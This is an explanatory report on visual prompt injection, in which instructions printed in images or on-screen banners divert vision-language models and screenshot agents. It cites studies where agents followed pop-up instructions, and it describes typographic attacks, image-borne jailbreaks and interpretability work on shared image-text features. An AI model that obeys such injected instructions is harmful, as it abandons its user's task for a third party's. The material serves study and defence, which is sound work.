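# Shared image and text features as a route for visual prompt injection

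## What a vision-language model does with an image, and what visual prompt injection is

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about charts, read scanned documents and, increasingly, operate computers. Because the models can read, any words in an image can affect what they do. Visual prompt injection is an attack in which a third party puts an instruction in an image the model will process, so that the model follows it instead of doing the task its user set.

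Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy the cheapest glasses on a large shopping site and leaves it unattended. This is a screenshot agent, a model that operates a computer or browser by looking at pictures of the screen and choosing clicks and keystrokes. Partway through the task, it opens a page with a banner across the top that, instead of an advertisement, contains an instruction to open a certain link. Most people would ignore it. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested agents in similar situations, using pop-ups on a replica of an Amazon page, and the agents often followed the instructions in the pop-ups.

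### From the screenshot to the click

A vision-language model first cuts an image into square patches. Anthropic's *Vision* documentation gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels for Claude models, so a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high becomes ⌈1920/28⌉ × ⌈1080/28⌉ = 69 × 39 = 2,691 patches (older Claude models shrink the picture first). OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches for GPT-6 Astra, which gives 60 × 34 = 2,040. A banner of 728 by 90 pixels, a common size for web advertisements, covers roughly a hundred of Claude's patches, or about 4% of the total.

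Next, an image encoder turns the patches into vectors. The best-studied encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and which a written label can easily mislead. *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026) gives the number of patches for this type of encoder as N = HW/P², where the image is H by W pixels and each patch is P pixels on a side. A 336-pixel square image with 14-pixel patches therefore has 576 patches. The encoder flattens each patch into a vector, adds an extra vector (the class token) at the start, and passes the sequence through a stack of transformer layers. The vectors exchange information in these layers, so a vector that began as the corner of a letter can come to contain information about the word around it, while the class token gathers a summary of the whole image.

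A small network, usually called a projector, converts the encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can use. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the projector has two layers and combines each 2-by-2 block of neighbouring features into a single vector of the same length as those the language model uses (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The projector's output vectors are the image tokens.

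In the next step, which matters most for injection, the image tokens join the tokens of the typed text in a single row. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the earlier Qwen2.5-VL does this: the patch vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token". An embedding is the vector that stands for a typed token when it enters the model. So the row for the shopping agent holds the developer's instructions, the request for cheap glasses and a couple of thousand image tokens, of which perhaps a hundred come from the banner. One stack of layers processes the whole row, and the model produces its output one token at a time, with each token depending on everything earlier in the row.

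For an agent, that output names an action, such as a left click at certain coordinates. A program outside the model performs the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it back, a cycle that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation calls the agent loop. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write the cycle as aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ), where the action aₜ at step t depends on the prompt p, the history hₜ of earlier screenshots and actions, and the current screenshot xₜ. Whoever made the banner controls only a corner of xₜ, but that corner stays in the history for later steps.

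### Where the image enters the language model

The account so far applies to models that insert all their image tokens at the input. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) calls these single-stage models and studies two of them, Phi-4 and InternVL3.5. LLaVA-1.5, which interpretability researchers often study, is also single-stage. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes it as a direct bridge from a CLIP encoder to a language model.

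The other main design, DeepStack, adds more image features inside the language model. Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate levels of its encoder, passes each set through its own projector, and adds the results to the image tokens' vectors in the first three layers of the language model. This doesn't lengthen the token sequence, because the extra features are added to existing tokens. In the original DeepStack model, the extra features come from a higher-resolution view of the same image.

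Models with the same wiring can differ in how much they use the image features that enter after the input. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the input and the later entries different versions of one photograph, with a single object recoloured from red to blue, and asking the model for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers changed when only the later entries received the recoloured object, against 5% when only the input did. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, recolouring the object only at the input changed 65–74% of the answers, and recolouring it only at the later entries changed none. Written words may behave differently from colours. However, when the researchers degraded the image at the input and the later entries and then restored only the later ones, the two Qwen models regained little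 of their ability to read short text, which hints that they make little use of the later entries for words too.

Not every developer has adopted the second entry. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares training with and without DeepStack. The scores were mixed and mostly similar, and the final model omits it. Qwen describes its newer Qwen3.5 models as using "early fusion" training on multimodal tokens, which emphasizes learning from images and text together. The method for counting image patches in Claude and GPT-6 is public because customers pay by the token, but the architecture that processes those patches is not. Almost everything known about the mechanism therefore comes from open-weight models, many of them small, and applying it to the agents people actually use takes some extrapolation.

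### Tools for looking inside

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every position in the row. Each layer adds to this vector rather than overwriting it. In the notation of *Beyond Token Stacking*, attention turns x into x + MHSA(Norm(x)), and a feed-forward network then adds its own term in the same way. If an early layer records in a banner patch's vector that the patch contains letters, later layers can still use that information. Each layer has many attention heads, which carry information between positions. For instance, while the model is generating a price, one head might copy the digits from the patches that show the price tag.

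A feature is a neuron, or a direction in these vectors, that responds to one recognisable concept. A feature for discounts would respond strongly to patches with a sale sticker and weakly to patches of blank background. If it also responded strongly to the typed word "discount", it would be a cross-modal feature. A central question for the rest of this report is whether models have many cross-modal features and use them.

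Researchers find features in several ways. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, the numbers inside the running model, to test what information they hold. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), researchers wrapped identical passages in the markers for different roles, such as the user's message or the model's own reasoning, and trained probes to tell the roles apart. Because the wording was identical, the probes could distinguish the passages only by role. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't choose a concept in advance, but work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Steinberg and Gal recount that Joseph and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features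 for written text in CLIP, then removed those features to suppress CLIP's reading of text.

To learn what a part of a model does, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation switches off a head or a direction to test whether the model needs it. Steinberg and Gal zeroed the 93 heads in a Qwen3-VL model that attended most selectively to text in images, and reading accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. Switching off 93 random heads lowered it by about 2.1 points, a useful comparison because almost any damage lowers some score. To remove a direction d (of length one) from a vector h, researchers compute h − (h·d)d, which leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. Steering adds a chosen vector while the model runs, to test whether that direction is enough to produce a behaviour. For example, researchers could subtract the average activations on rude replies from the average on polite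 ones, add the difference during a new conversation and see whether the reply becomes more polite.

### Three attacks that look alike

Written words in an image serve several kinds of attacker. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort attacks by what the attacker is after. Leaving aside the poisoning of training data, their families are attacks on correctness, on safety rules and on control of the model's behaviour. With words in pixels as the means, these become three attacks:

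| Attack | Who attacks | What the attacker wants | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic attack | Anyone who can put a label in the picture | A wrong judgement of what the image shows | The model gives the false answer |
| Image-borne jailbreak | The user | Output that the model ought to refuse | The model produces it |
| Visual prompt injection | A third party | A diversion from the user's task | The model does the attacker's task |

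All of these could happen in the shop. A seller photographs plastic frames beside a card that reads "titanium", and the agent reports titanium frames. The agent is still working for its user but has the facts wrong. A user uploads a picture of a written request for something forbidden, hoping that safety training on typed requests won't carry over to pictures. The banner is different from both. Its order can be ordinary, since browsing agents routinely open links, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may have no reason to refuse it. Cao and colleagues make the same criticism of guard models, which mostly check for harmful content and can miss a malicious task that resembles normal use.

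The attacker also needs very little access. Du and colleagues' SnapGuard threat model includes a dishonest seller who uploads product images and a dishonest owner of the whole site, neither of whom has to break into anything. In Cao and colleagues' threat model, the attacker also doesn't know what the user asked for.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) uses "typographic prompt injection" for harmful requests rendered as images to get past text filters, and *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) uses it for a jailbreak prompt turned into a picture. Both are jailbreaks by the division above, and their results are weak evidence about the banner. Some papers also call it injection when an attack uses a pattern of pixel changes with no legible words, which doesn't depend on the model reading text.

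The usual measure for all of these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares attacks that push the same wrong answer through different channels. On one set of visual questions, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer 58.69% of the time when the misleading text was typed, 50.34% when it was in the picture and 24.27% when it was spoken. The order varies by model, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash, text in the picture was the strongest channel.

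Defining a successful attack takes more care when the target is an agent. Cao and colleagues report how often the agent attempted the malicious task and how often it completed it, judging each case by a majority vote of three language models. An agent that follows the banner's link and then gets lost has attempted the task without completing it, so the completion rate alone can make an incompetent agent look safe.

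### Why nothing marks the banner as data

Older technologies had this problem too. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection to the telephone network when control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a whistle into the receiver could work the switches. Engineers fixed that by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ends up running as a command. Parameterised queries fix this by guaranteeing that the database never executes the user's text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'".

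Chat formats contain markers for who is speaking, and developers train models to heed them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that ranks instructions by their source. The first version of that specification, quoted in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, told models to treat instructions inside images as information, not as orders. But models learn such rules through training and can fail to apply them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that a model can internally represent injected text as having the role it imitates.

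Images make this harder because any marker applies to the whole picture. In Anthropic's agent loop, the screenshot comes back as a tool result inside a message with the user's role, so the price, the "Buy Now" button and the banner all have the same status. A rule against acting on any text in an image would block the attack, but it would also stop the agent from shopping, because the agent needs to read the buttons to know where to click. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injections and runs classifiers over screenshots, but it still warns developers that instructions in images "might override your instructions".

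### Read, shared, obeyed

Image tokens and typed tokens pass through the same layers, but that does not by itself show that the banner works because the model handles its words exactly as if the user had typed them.

The image encoder may not pick up small or faint print as words, in which case the model can't read the banner as an instruction. If the model does read the words, it may still process them differently from typed words. Both kinds of text pass through the same layers, but pictured text could use its own attention heads and directions and meet typed text only near the output, or hardly at all. The model may also read an instruction without obeying it. Shopping pages are full of imperatives to subscribe, hurry and buy now, and a useful agent reads them and carries on with its task. Reading therefore can't be the whole explanation, and neither can shared features if the ignored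 slogans activate them just as strongly as the banner does. The most telling experiment would remove a shared feature and leave a model that can still transcribe the banner but no longer clicks on the link.

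## Whether pictures and words share internal features

A vision-language model processes a photograph of a sale sticker, a picture of a banner with the word "discount" printed on it, and the word "discount" typed by a user in the same layers. Researchers disagree about how much the model's features for these three inputs have in common, partly because they use "shared" in different senses.

### Three senses of "shared"

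In the simplest sense, pictures and words share a unit when a single neuron or dictionary feature fires for a sticker depicting a concept, the printed word for it and the typed word. To find a shared unit, researchers present a concept in all three forms, record which units fire each time, and check that those units do not fire for other concepts. They then have to ablate the unit and see whether the model performs worse on all three forms.

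A model could also have two separate features, one for the pictured discount and one for the typed discount, that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so a cosine of 0.5 suggests that the features are related. The causal test is to add a direction learned from typed words to the model's activations for an image. If the model starts describing a discount that isn't in the picture, the text direction can substitute for the image direction.

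Two features that point in unrelated directions can also share a circuit if they feed the same later part of the model, such as an attention head that copies prices into the answer. To show this, researchers ablate the later part and check that the model loses both abilities, or copy that part's activity from a run with the typed word into a run with the printed one and check that the answer stays the same. A sparse autoencoder trained on an earlier layer would not reveal a shared circuit.

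The difference matters for detecting the banner in the shopping example. If the model uses shared units, a detector trained on typed instructions should also work on printed ones. If it has only aligned directions, the detector would pick up a weaker signal. If it has only a shared circuit, the detector would have to be applied to the right part of the model.

### The Spider-Man and finance neurons

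The best-known evidence for shared units comes from CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and to an image of the written word "spider". A finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to a written string of dollar signs.

Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron by looking at dataset examples, the images in a large dataset that make a given neuron fire most strongly. When a neuron's top examples include photographs, comic-book drawings and lettering, the obvious thing they share is the concept. But top examples can mislead, and the team noticed that some neurons behave differently at medium activations than at strong ones. So they also generated images that excite a neuron, labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to see what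 certain neurons' activations implied about an image's content, and rendered dictionary words as pictures to see which neurons responded. The framing came from neuroscience, where researchers had recorded single human brain cells that respond to both a person's face and that person's written name.

CLIP has one network for images and another for captions, and its "multimodal" neurons are in the image network. They respond only to pictures, including pictures of the word "spider", so they show that things and printed words share features but provide no evidence about typed words. This partly answers the question for visual prompt injection, because it shows that an image encoder can turn lettering into a concept before any language model is involved. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed typographic attacks because the team had discovered that CLIP used text to classify images, as in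 the famous case of an apple labelled "iPod".

The neurons come from a version of CLIP built on an older, convolutional network. Most current vision-language models use transformer encoders, so this finding does not establish whether they have similar neurons.

### Dictionaries of photographs and captions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so later researchers mostly switched to sparse autoencoders. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained them on the outputs of four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). They used 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Each embedding is one vector for a whole photograph or caption, and CLIP-type training pulls the vectors of a matching photograph and caption together.

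For each feature i, with activation zᵢ, the researchers calculated a modality score:

scoreᵢ = E_image[zᵢ] / (E_image[zᵢ] + E_text[zᵢ])

Here E means the average over all images or all captions. A feature that averages 0.9 on images and 0.1 on captions scores 0.9, and one that averages the same on both scores 0.5. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. Some scored near 0.5, but when the researchers weighted features by how strongly they fire on average, nearly all of the weight was on features for a single modality.

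By this measure shared units are rare, even in models trained specifically to match pictures with text. To find out what connects the two sides, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score for each pair of features:

Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ(image) · zⱼ(caption)] × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The first factor is co-activation, which is the activation of feature i on a photograph times the activation of feature j on its caption, averaged over all matching pairs. If a surfboard feature has activation 0.8 on a beach photograph and a surfing feature has 0.5 on its caption, that pair contributes 0.4 to the average. The second factor is the cosine between the two features' directions. The bridge is strong when the features are often active together and point in similar directions. If their directions are at right angles, the score is zero even if they are always active together. The visual feature for surfboards had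 strong bridges to a cluster of related descriptions rather than to one counterpart.

Bridges are evidence that directions are aligned, but not that the model relies on them, because the score uses only activations and angles. Nobody removed one end of a bridge to check whether the model could still match surfboards to captions about surfing.

The dictionary is less reliable for rare features than for common ones. The researchers trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 activations with different random starting points, and their dictionaries of 4,096 features had an average similarity of only 0.16. The 512 most active features, which account for about 99% of all activation, matched much better, at 0.92. Common features such as "red" or "two women" appeared every time, while rare ones such as "yaks" often didn't. Printed instructions to open a link are surely rare in COCO photographs,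 so the absence of a feature for them in a dictionary like this would be little evidence that SigLIP2 doesn't represent them.

### The modality gap

Part of the separation between images and text is a general offset called the modality gap. Image embeddings occupy one narrow cone of the space and text embeddings occupy another, so on average two images are closer to each other than an image is to a caption.

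If the features in Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionaries only reflected this offset, each feature's direction would separate images from text well. When the researchers used each direction as a classifier, many of the most active ones did, but a substantial number performed close to chance, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2. So some features fire for only one modality even though their directions barely distinguish the two.

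They attribute some of the separation to the autoencoder itself. To keep its output sparse, it keeps the strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and a surfing direction reaches 0.6 on photographs and 0.45 on captions. The model represents the concept in both cases, but the autoencoder's surfing feature fires only for photographs. A count of shared features from a sparse autoencoder can therefore be too low.

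### One dictionary or two

If the same concept has different directions for images and text, forcing both into one dictionary could be a mistake. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions differ in *Same Concept, Different Directions* by training one autoencoder on images and another on captions. They paired features whose activations rise and fall together on matching photographs and captions, then measured the angle between the two directions in each pair.

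One pair of image and text features clearly represented baseball. Their activations had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. A policeman pair had a distance of 0.50, or 60 degrees. Across CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, pairs with more correlated activations tended to have closer directions, but even pairs with correlations of at least 0.8 pointed in clearly different directions.

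Lee and colleagues also explain why a joint dictionary splits concepts. They write an image embedding as x = Σ zᵢφᵢ and its caption's embedding as y = Σ zᵢψᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of concept i and φᵢ and ψᵢ are its image and text directions. An autoencoder with enough entries reconstructs its inputs best by giving φᵢ and ψᵢ separate entries, so the concept appears as two features. Earlier methods add a penalty that pushes the two into one entry. If the penalty is strong enough, the best single entry points halfway between them, and the reconstruction loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared activation, where ρ is the cosine between φᵢ and ψᵢ. For the baseball pair, ρ is 0.58, so the fraction lost is (1 − 0.58)/2 = 0.21.

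They propose keeping the two dictionaries separate and pairing the features afterwards by correlation. To compare methods, they encoded COCO photographs and captions as feature activations and checked how often the correct partner ranked first. They also classified ImageNet photographs from the activations. All the methods used the same number of parameters and the same CLIP model.

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error (COCO) | Right caption first | Right photograph first | ImageNet accuracy |
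|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with an "iso-energy" penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with a "group-sparse" penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two, unpaired | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The unpaired dictionaries fail because feature 12 in one is unrelated to feature 12 in the other. Pairing them more than doubles the best retrieval result from a shared dictionary without making reconstruction worse. The group-sparse penalty still does slightly better on ImageNet, and 16% is low in absolute terms.

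The paper also derives a link to the modality gap. If every concept had the same direction in both modalities, a photograph and its caption would have identical embeddings. They don't, so at least one concept must have a different direction in each modality. The proof is correct, but it assumes that a photograph and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" leaves out the clouds, the time of day and the breed, and some of the gap could come from this missing content rather than different directions. Comparing a typed sentence with a picture of it would be much cleaner, since the picture adds only a font and a background.

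Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, keep the single dictionary and try to improve it. They trained on image patches and text tokens together at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model. An ordinary autoencoder treats each patch separately, so a feature for a park bench may also fire on patches of grass. Their version first groups patches into regions, based on the model's attention and the distance between patches. It then penalises features that fire in several regions and encourages patches in the same region to activate the same few features.

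Language models labelled each feature by summarising the pictures and the texts that activated it most strongly, then judged whether the two summaries agreed. With the ordinary autoencoder, 66–77% of the interpretable features responded to both pictures and text. Only 29–33% of those features had matching meanings, even though the test was lenient and counted any consistency score above zero. One matching feature responded to dogs with their tongues out, while a mismatched one responded to pictures of pugs and the typed word "umpire".

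The structured version raised the rate of matching meanings to 32–37% but left fewer features that responded to both modalities. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all interpretable features that respond to both with the same meaning. This share fell from about 25% to 18% at layer 10 and rose from about 23% to 24% at layer 5. The method seems to reduce mismatched features more than it reveals hidden shared ones. Liao and colleagues didn't compare it with separate dictionaries, so their results don't answer Lee and colleagues' objection.

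Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most features belong to one modality, while Liao and colleagues found that most respond to both. These results need not conflict, because the first comes from the output of an encoder and the second from inside a language model, and they use different criteria. A feature that fires strongly for pictures and only weakly for a few odd words is single-modality by Papadimitriou and colleagues' weighting but can count as multimodal by Liao and colleagues' labels. The "umpire" case shows why Liao and colleagues' looser criterion is risky for a claim about injection.

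### What overlaps inside LLaVA

The banner's words have to take effect in the language model, where there is less evidence of shared features. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied the middle layers of LLaVA 1.5. They asked the model to define an object, such as a clock, without showing it an image, and recorded which sparse autoencoder features fired. Then they showed it a picture of a clock and asked for a description that didn't name the object. For nearly all the classes they examined, the most active 1% of features overlapped heavily between the two tasks.

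The researchers call this a qualitative observation, and the design limits it further. On the image side, the features came from the model's written response, so the experiment compares two pieces of text about clocks. It shows that a picture can lead the model to the same features as a typed question by the time the model is writing its response. The image tokens may have had quite different features, in which case the result is at most a hint of a shared circuit.

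In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied image tokens directly in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. They first showed that the model has usable directions for pictured objects by making steering vectors from the image-token activations for pairs of object types and adding these vectors to the image tokens of new pictures. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting but changing the object.

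Next they ran the causal test for aligned directions. They built the same kind of steering vector from text in two ways, using either the vectors the model uses to convert its final state into output words or the activations of the typed class names at the layer in question. When added to image tokens, neither version did better than random vectors, while vectors made from images did far better.

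This fits well with the angles Lee and colleagues reported, although they studied encoders, not language models. In their steering experiment, they used captions to find a concept's text feature, looked up its partner in the image dictionary and added the partner's direction to the image. This worked better than using the shared dictionaries, which suggests that knowing which features correspond is useful even though the features aren't interchangeable.

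Rajaram and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text and image tokens together at five layers and asked human raters to interpret a sample of the features, who judged more of them to be multimodal in the later layers. The researchers also set all the image tokens to zero from a given layer onwards. The damage was catastrophic when this began in the early layers but negligible after layer 12 of 32, because by then the model had moved the information it needed from the picture into the text tokens. The raters' judgements therefore seem to support sharing, but the increase comes at depths where this model, when describing photographs, has largely stopped using the image tokens.

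### Whether image tokens turn into language

The timing may differ for words printed in an image. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, trained three designs of vision-language model on the same data. In the in-context design, image tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, as they do in LLaVA. The other two designs keep the image out of that sequence. One adds attention blocks between the language model's layers to read from the image, and the other supplies image features to the model's existing attention at each layer.

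The in-context design scored best overall, with its largest leads on video and on reading text in images. According to the researchers, it reads better because a printed character or word often spans several patches. Only in-context image tokens can attend to each other, layer after layer, which lets the model assemble the pieces.

They then followed the image and text tokens through the layers of a model with half a billion parameters. In the in-context design, the two sets sat in separate cones in the middle layers and merged by the last ones. In the other two designs, they stayed apart at every layer. These results come from a projection onto three dimensions, which can hide separation along other directions, so the sets may not have merged completely. Still, the designs clearly differ, and convergence on the language space seems to depend on architecture.

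When the in-context model answered general questions about images, its attention to the image tokens faded with depth, in line with Rajaram and colleagues' results. On a text-reading benchmark, its attention stayed high through the middle and deep layers. The researchers also filtered the finest spatial detail out of the image tokens at different depths. This hurt the in-context models most, and filtering the middle layers caused the largest drops on text and charts. So a model reading text still uses detailed image tokens at depths where it no longer uses them for a photograph. It might therefore process printed words, unlike pictures of hay bales, with the more shared features of the later layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the language model is reading something text-like by then, but their experiments don't isolate that effect.

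Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the opposite in another in-context model, PaliGemma-3B. In *Process then Retrieve*, they copied activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The average shift was 34.23 for text tokens and 0.20 for image tokens. They conclude that image tokens hardly change on their way through the model, in which case they would be unlikely to turn into language.

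A low number could also mean that the last layers barely use the image tokens, in which case their content doesn't matter. Attention to the image was low throughout, with a peak at layer 16. The experiment's question was how many objects the image contains, so it doesn't test reading. The two papers may disagree less than it seems, since Suharitdamrong and colleagues also found that image tokens change mostly in the late layers. Still, PaliGemma is a reason not to assume that every in-context model behaves like theirs.

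Typed words can also change image tokens. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed a question before an image of coloured shapes and found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B marks the shapes relevant to the question. A linear probe could distinguish relevant from irrelevant shapes in the middle and late layers, but performed at chance when the text contained no task. Adding the marking direction to another shape changed the model's answer, for example by making it include a blue cross when asked to count the green shapes. This intervention worked about 60% of the time for counting and almost always for yes/no and spatial questions. Directions learned on one task mostly worked on the others.

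The marking is a mechanism through which typed goals act on image tokens, not a picture feature or a word feature. It carried over from drawn shapes to photographs. An agent usually receives the user's request before the screenshot, so the same mechanism could mark the parts of a shop page that matter to the user. It is unknown whether a printed instruction can be marked in this way, or can redirect the marking to a different part of the page.

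### Claude and drawings made of characters

There is less public evidence about the models people actually use. Rajaram and colleagues recount that researchers used autoencoders trained only on text to find features in Claude that respond to both images and text, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Because the training included no images, these features are good candidates for shared units. They are hard to reconcile with the failure of text-derived steering in LLaVA-NeXT. Claude is a much larger model and may share more features between images and text. Alternatively, a feature may respond to an image even if steering with a text-derived direction can't change how the model interprets that image.

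In a later report in *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied ASCII art, in which letters and punctuation form a picture, and SVG, a code that describes shapes for a computer to draw. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Willison, 2025) quotes their finding that the feature that fires over the eyes of an ASCII face also fires for eyes in SVG code and in prose in several languages. They found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

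The work's title refers to "modalities", but all of these inputs are typed text, and none goes through an image encoder. The result shows that a language model can recognise a visual concept in very different strings of characters, but not that Claude has the same feature for a photographed eye or for the printed word "eye". The Spider-Man neuron is almost the reverse case, because its inputs were all pixels.

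### From a shared feature to an attack

The Spider-Man neuron does not by itself show that shared features are the channel through which a banner takes control of an agent. Several other things would also have to be true.

Nearly all the evidence above compares photographs with captions, so it may overstate or understate how much printed and typed words share features. A photograph of a dog shares only its meaning with the typed word "dog", while the printed word also shares its spelling, and a model that transcribes it must produce the same tokens. Printed and typed words could therefore be more alike inside the model than photographs and captions are. But a model could equally read print through specialised heads, without involving its concept features until late in processing. Some of the heads that read text in images also copy typed text, which would be a shared circuit. Only Goh and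 colleagues tested features on rendered words, and they did so in an image encoder. Suharitdamrong and colleagues' reading experiments are relevant to print but don't identify individual features.

The shared features would also have to represent more than topics. Almost all the known examples represent things such as baseballs, surfboards and dogs, whereas "Open this link" combines an action, an object and a demand to act now. Features for links and for opening things would also fire on the shop's ordinary buttons, so they could explain how the banner's content reaches the language model but not why the agent obeys it.

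Even a successful attack need not depend on cross-modal features. Many agents write a short description of the screen or a plan before they act. If the agent writes that it should now open the link, the instruction also becomes text in the agent's own output, and the layers that choose the click can use it like any other text. The overlap that Olson and colleagues reported arose in this way, after the model had begun to put the picture into words. An agent with entirely separate features for printed and typed instructions could therefore still be vulnerable, and a defence that monitored only the image tokens would miss the step where the instruction becomes text.

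## How written words take over an image encoder

In 2021, Goh and colleagues put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They also drew dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle. The dollar signs activated CLIP's finance neuron, which also responds to piggy banks, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. An attacker can do this with just a pen, without knowing anything about the model.

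CLIP is easy to mislead in this way because of how it classifies images. It has no fixed list of categories. A user who wants to sort apples from iPods writes a caption for each, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and CLIP's text encoder turns each caption into a vector. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector of the same length, using the class token from its last layer. CLIP's answer is the caption c whose vector has the largest cosine with the image's:

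answer = arg max over c of cos(image, caption c)

The label only has to move the image's vector closer to the "iPod" caption than to the "apple" caption; it doesn't have to make the apple look like an iPod. Writing the caption's key word on the picture is a very effective way to do this. CLIP learned from web images and their captions, which often repeat words visible in the images.

A label on an apple is a much simpler attack than the shopping banner, but both have to pass through an image encoder. Researchers have traced the effect of written words in image encoders to particular attention heads.

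### Sticky notes on real objects

Early collections of typographic attacks were small or used software to paste words onto existing photographs. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Nine people took the pictures on different phones, and the set covers 660 object labels and 206 words. Each photograph also has two edited versions. One covers the writing with a patch of the note's own colour, and the other replaces it with the same word in a computer font. All three versions are otherwise identical, so any difference in accuracy comes from the writing.

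The researchers had 99 encoders choose between two captions for each photograph, one naming the object and one naming the written word. Guessing would score 50%. Handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the computer font lowered it by 36. The OpenAI encoder that LLaVA uses fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so it chose the word on the note over the object about two times in three.

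Training data made a large difference, even with the same architecture. A ViT-B/16 trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, scored 88.7% on the photographs with notes. (In these names, the letter gives the size of the transformer, from B for "base" up to bigG, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels.) Another ViT-B/16 scored 71.2% after training on a part of CommonPool that OpenAI's CLIP had selected, by keeping images whose captions it rated as close matches. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter passes on CLIP's weakness. A likely reason is that CLIP rates a picture of words highly when the caption repeats them, so the filter favours examples that teach an encoder to read.

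Some encoders lost almost no accuracy when writing was added to the photographs, but a small drop doesn't always mean an encoder is good. The versions with the least training data scored only 73–76% on the photographs without writing, and about the same with it. They probably never learned to recognize written words. Including them lowers the average drop to 26 points, which understates the problem for encoders that people would want to use.

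Patch size seems to matter for a similar reason, since smaller patches preserve more of the shape of each letter. Of two encoders of the same size trained on the same data, the one with 32-pixel patches scored 74.7% and the one with 16-pixel patches scored 69.2%. The pattern has exceptions, though, and most of the encoders with the smallest patches are also larger models. Across all the encoders, larger notes did more damage than small ones.

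The team put the same choice to full vision-language models, as a question with two lettered answers:

| Model | Writing hidden | Handwritten note |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

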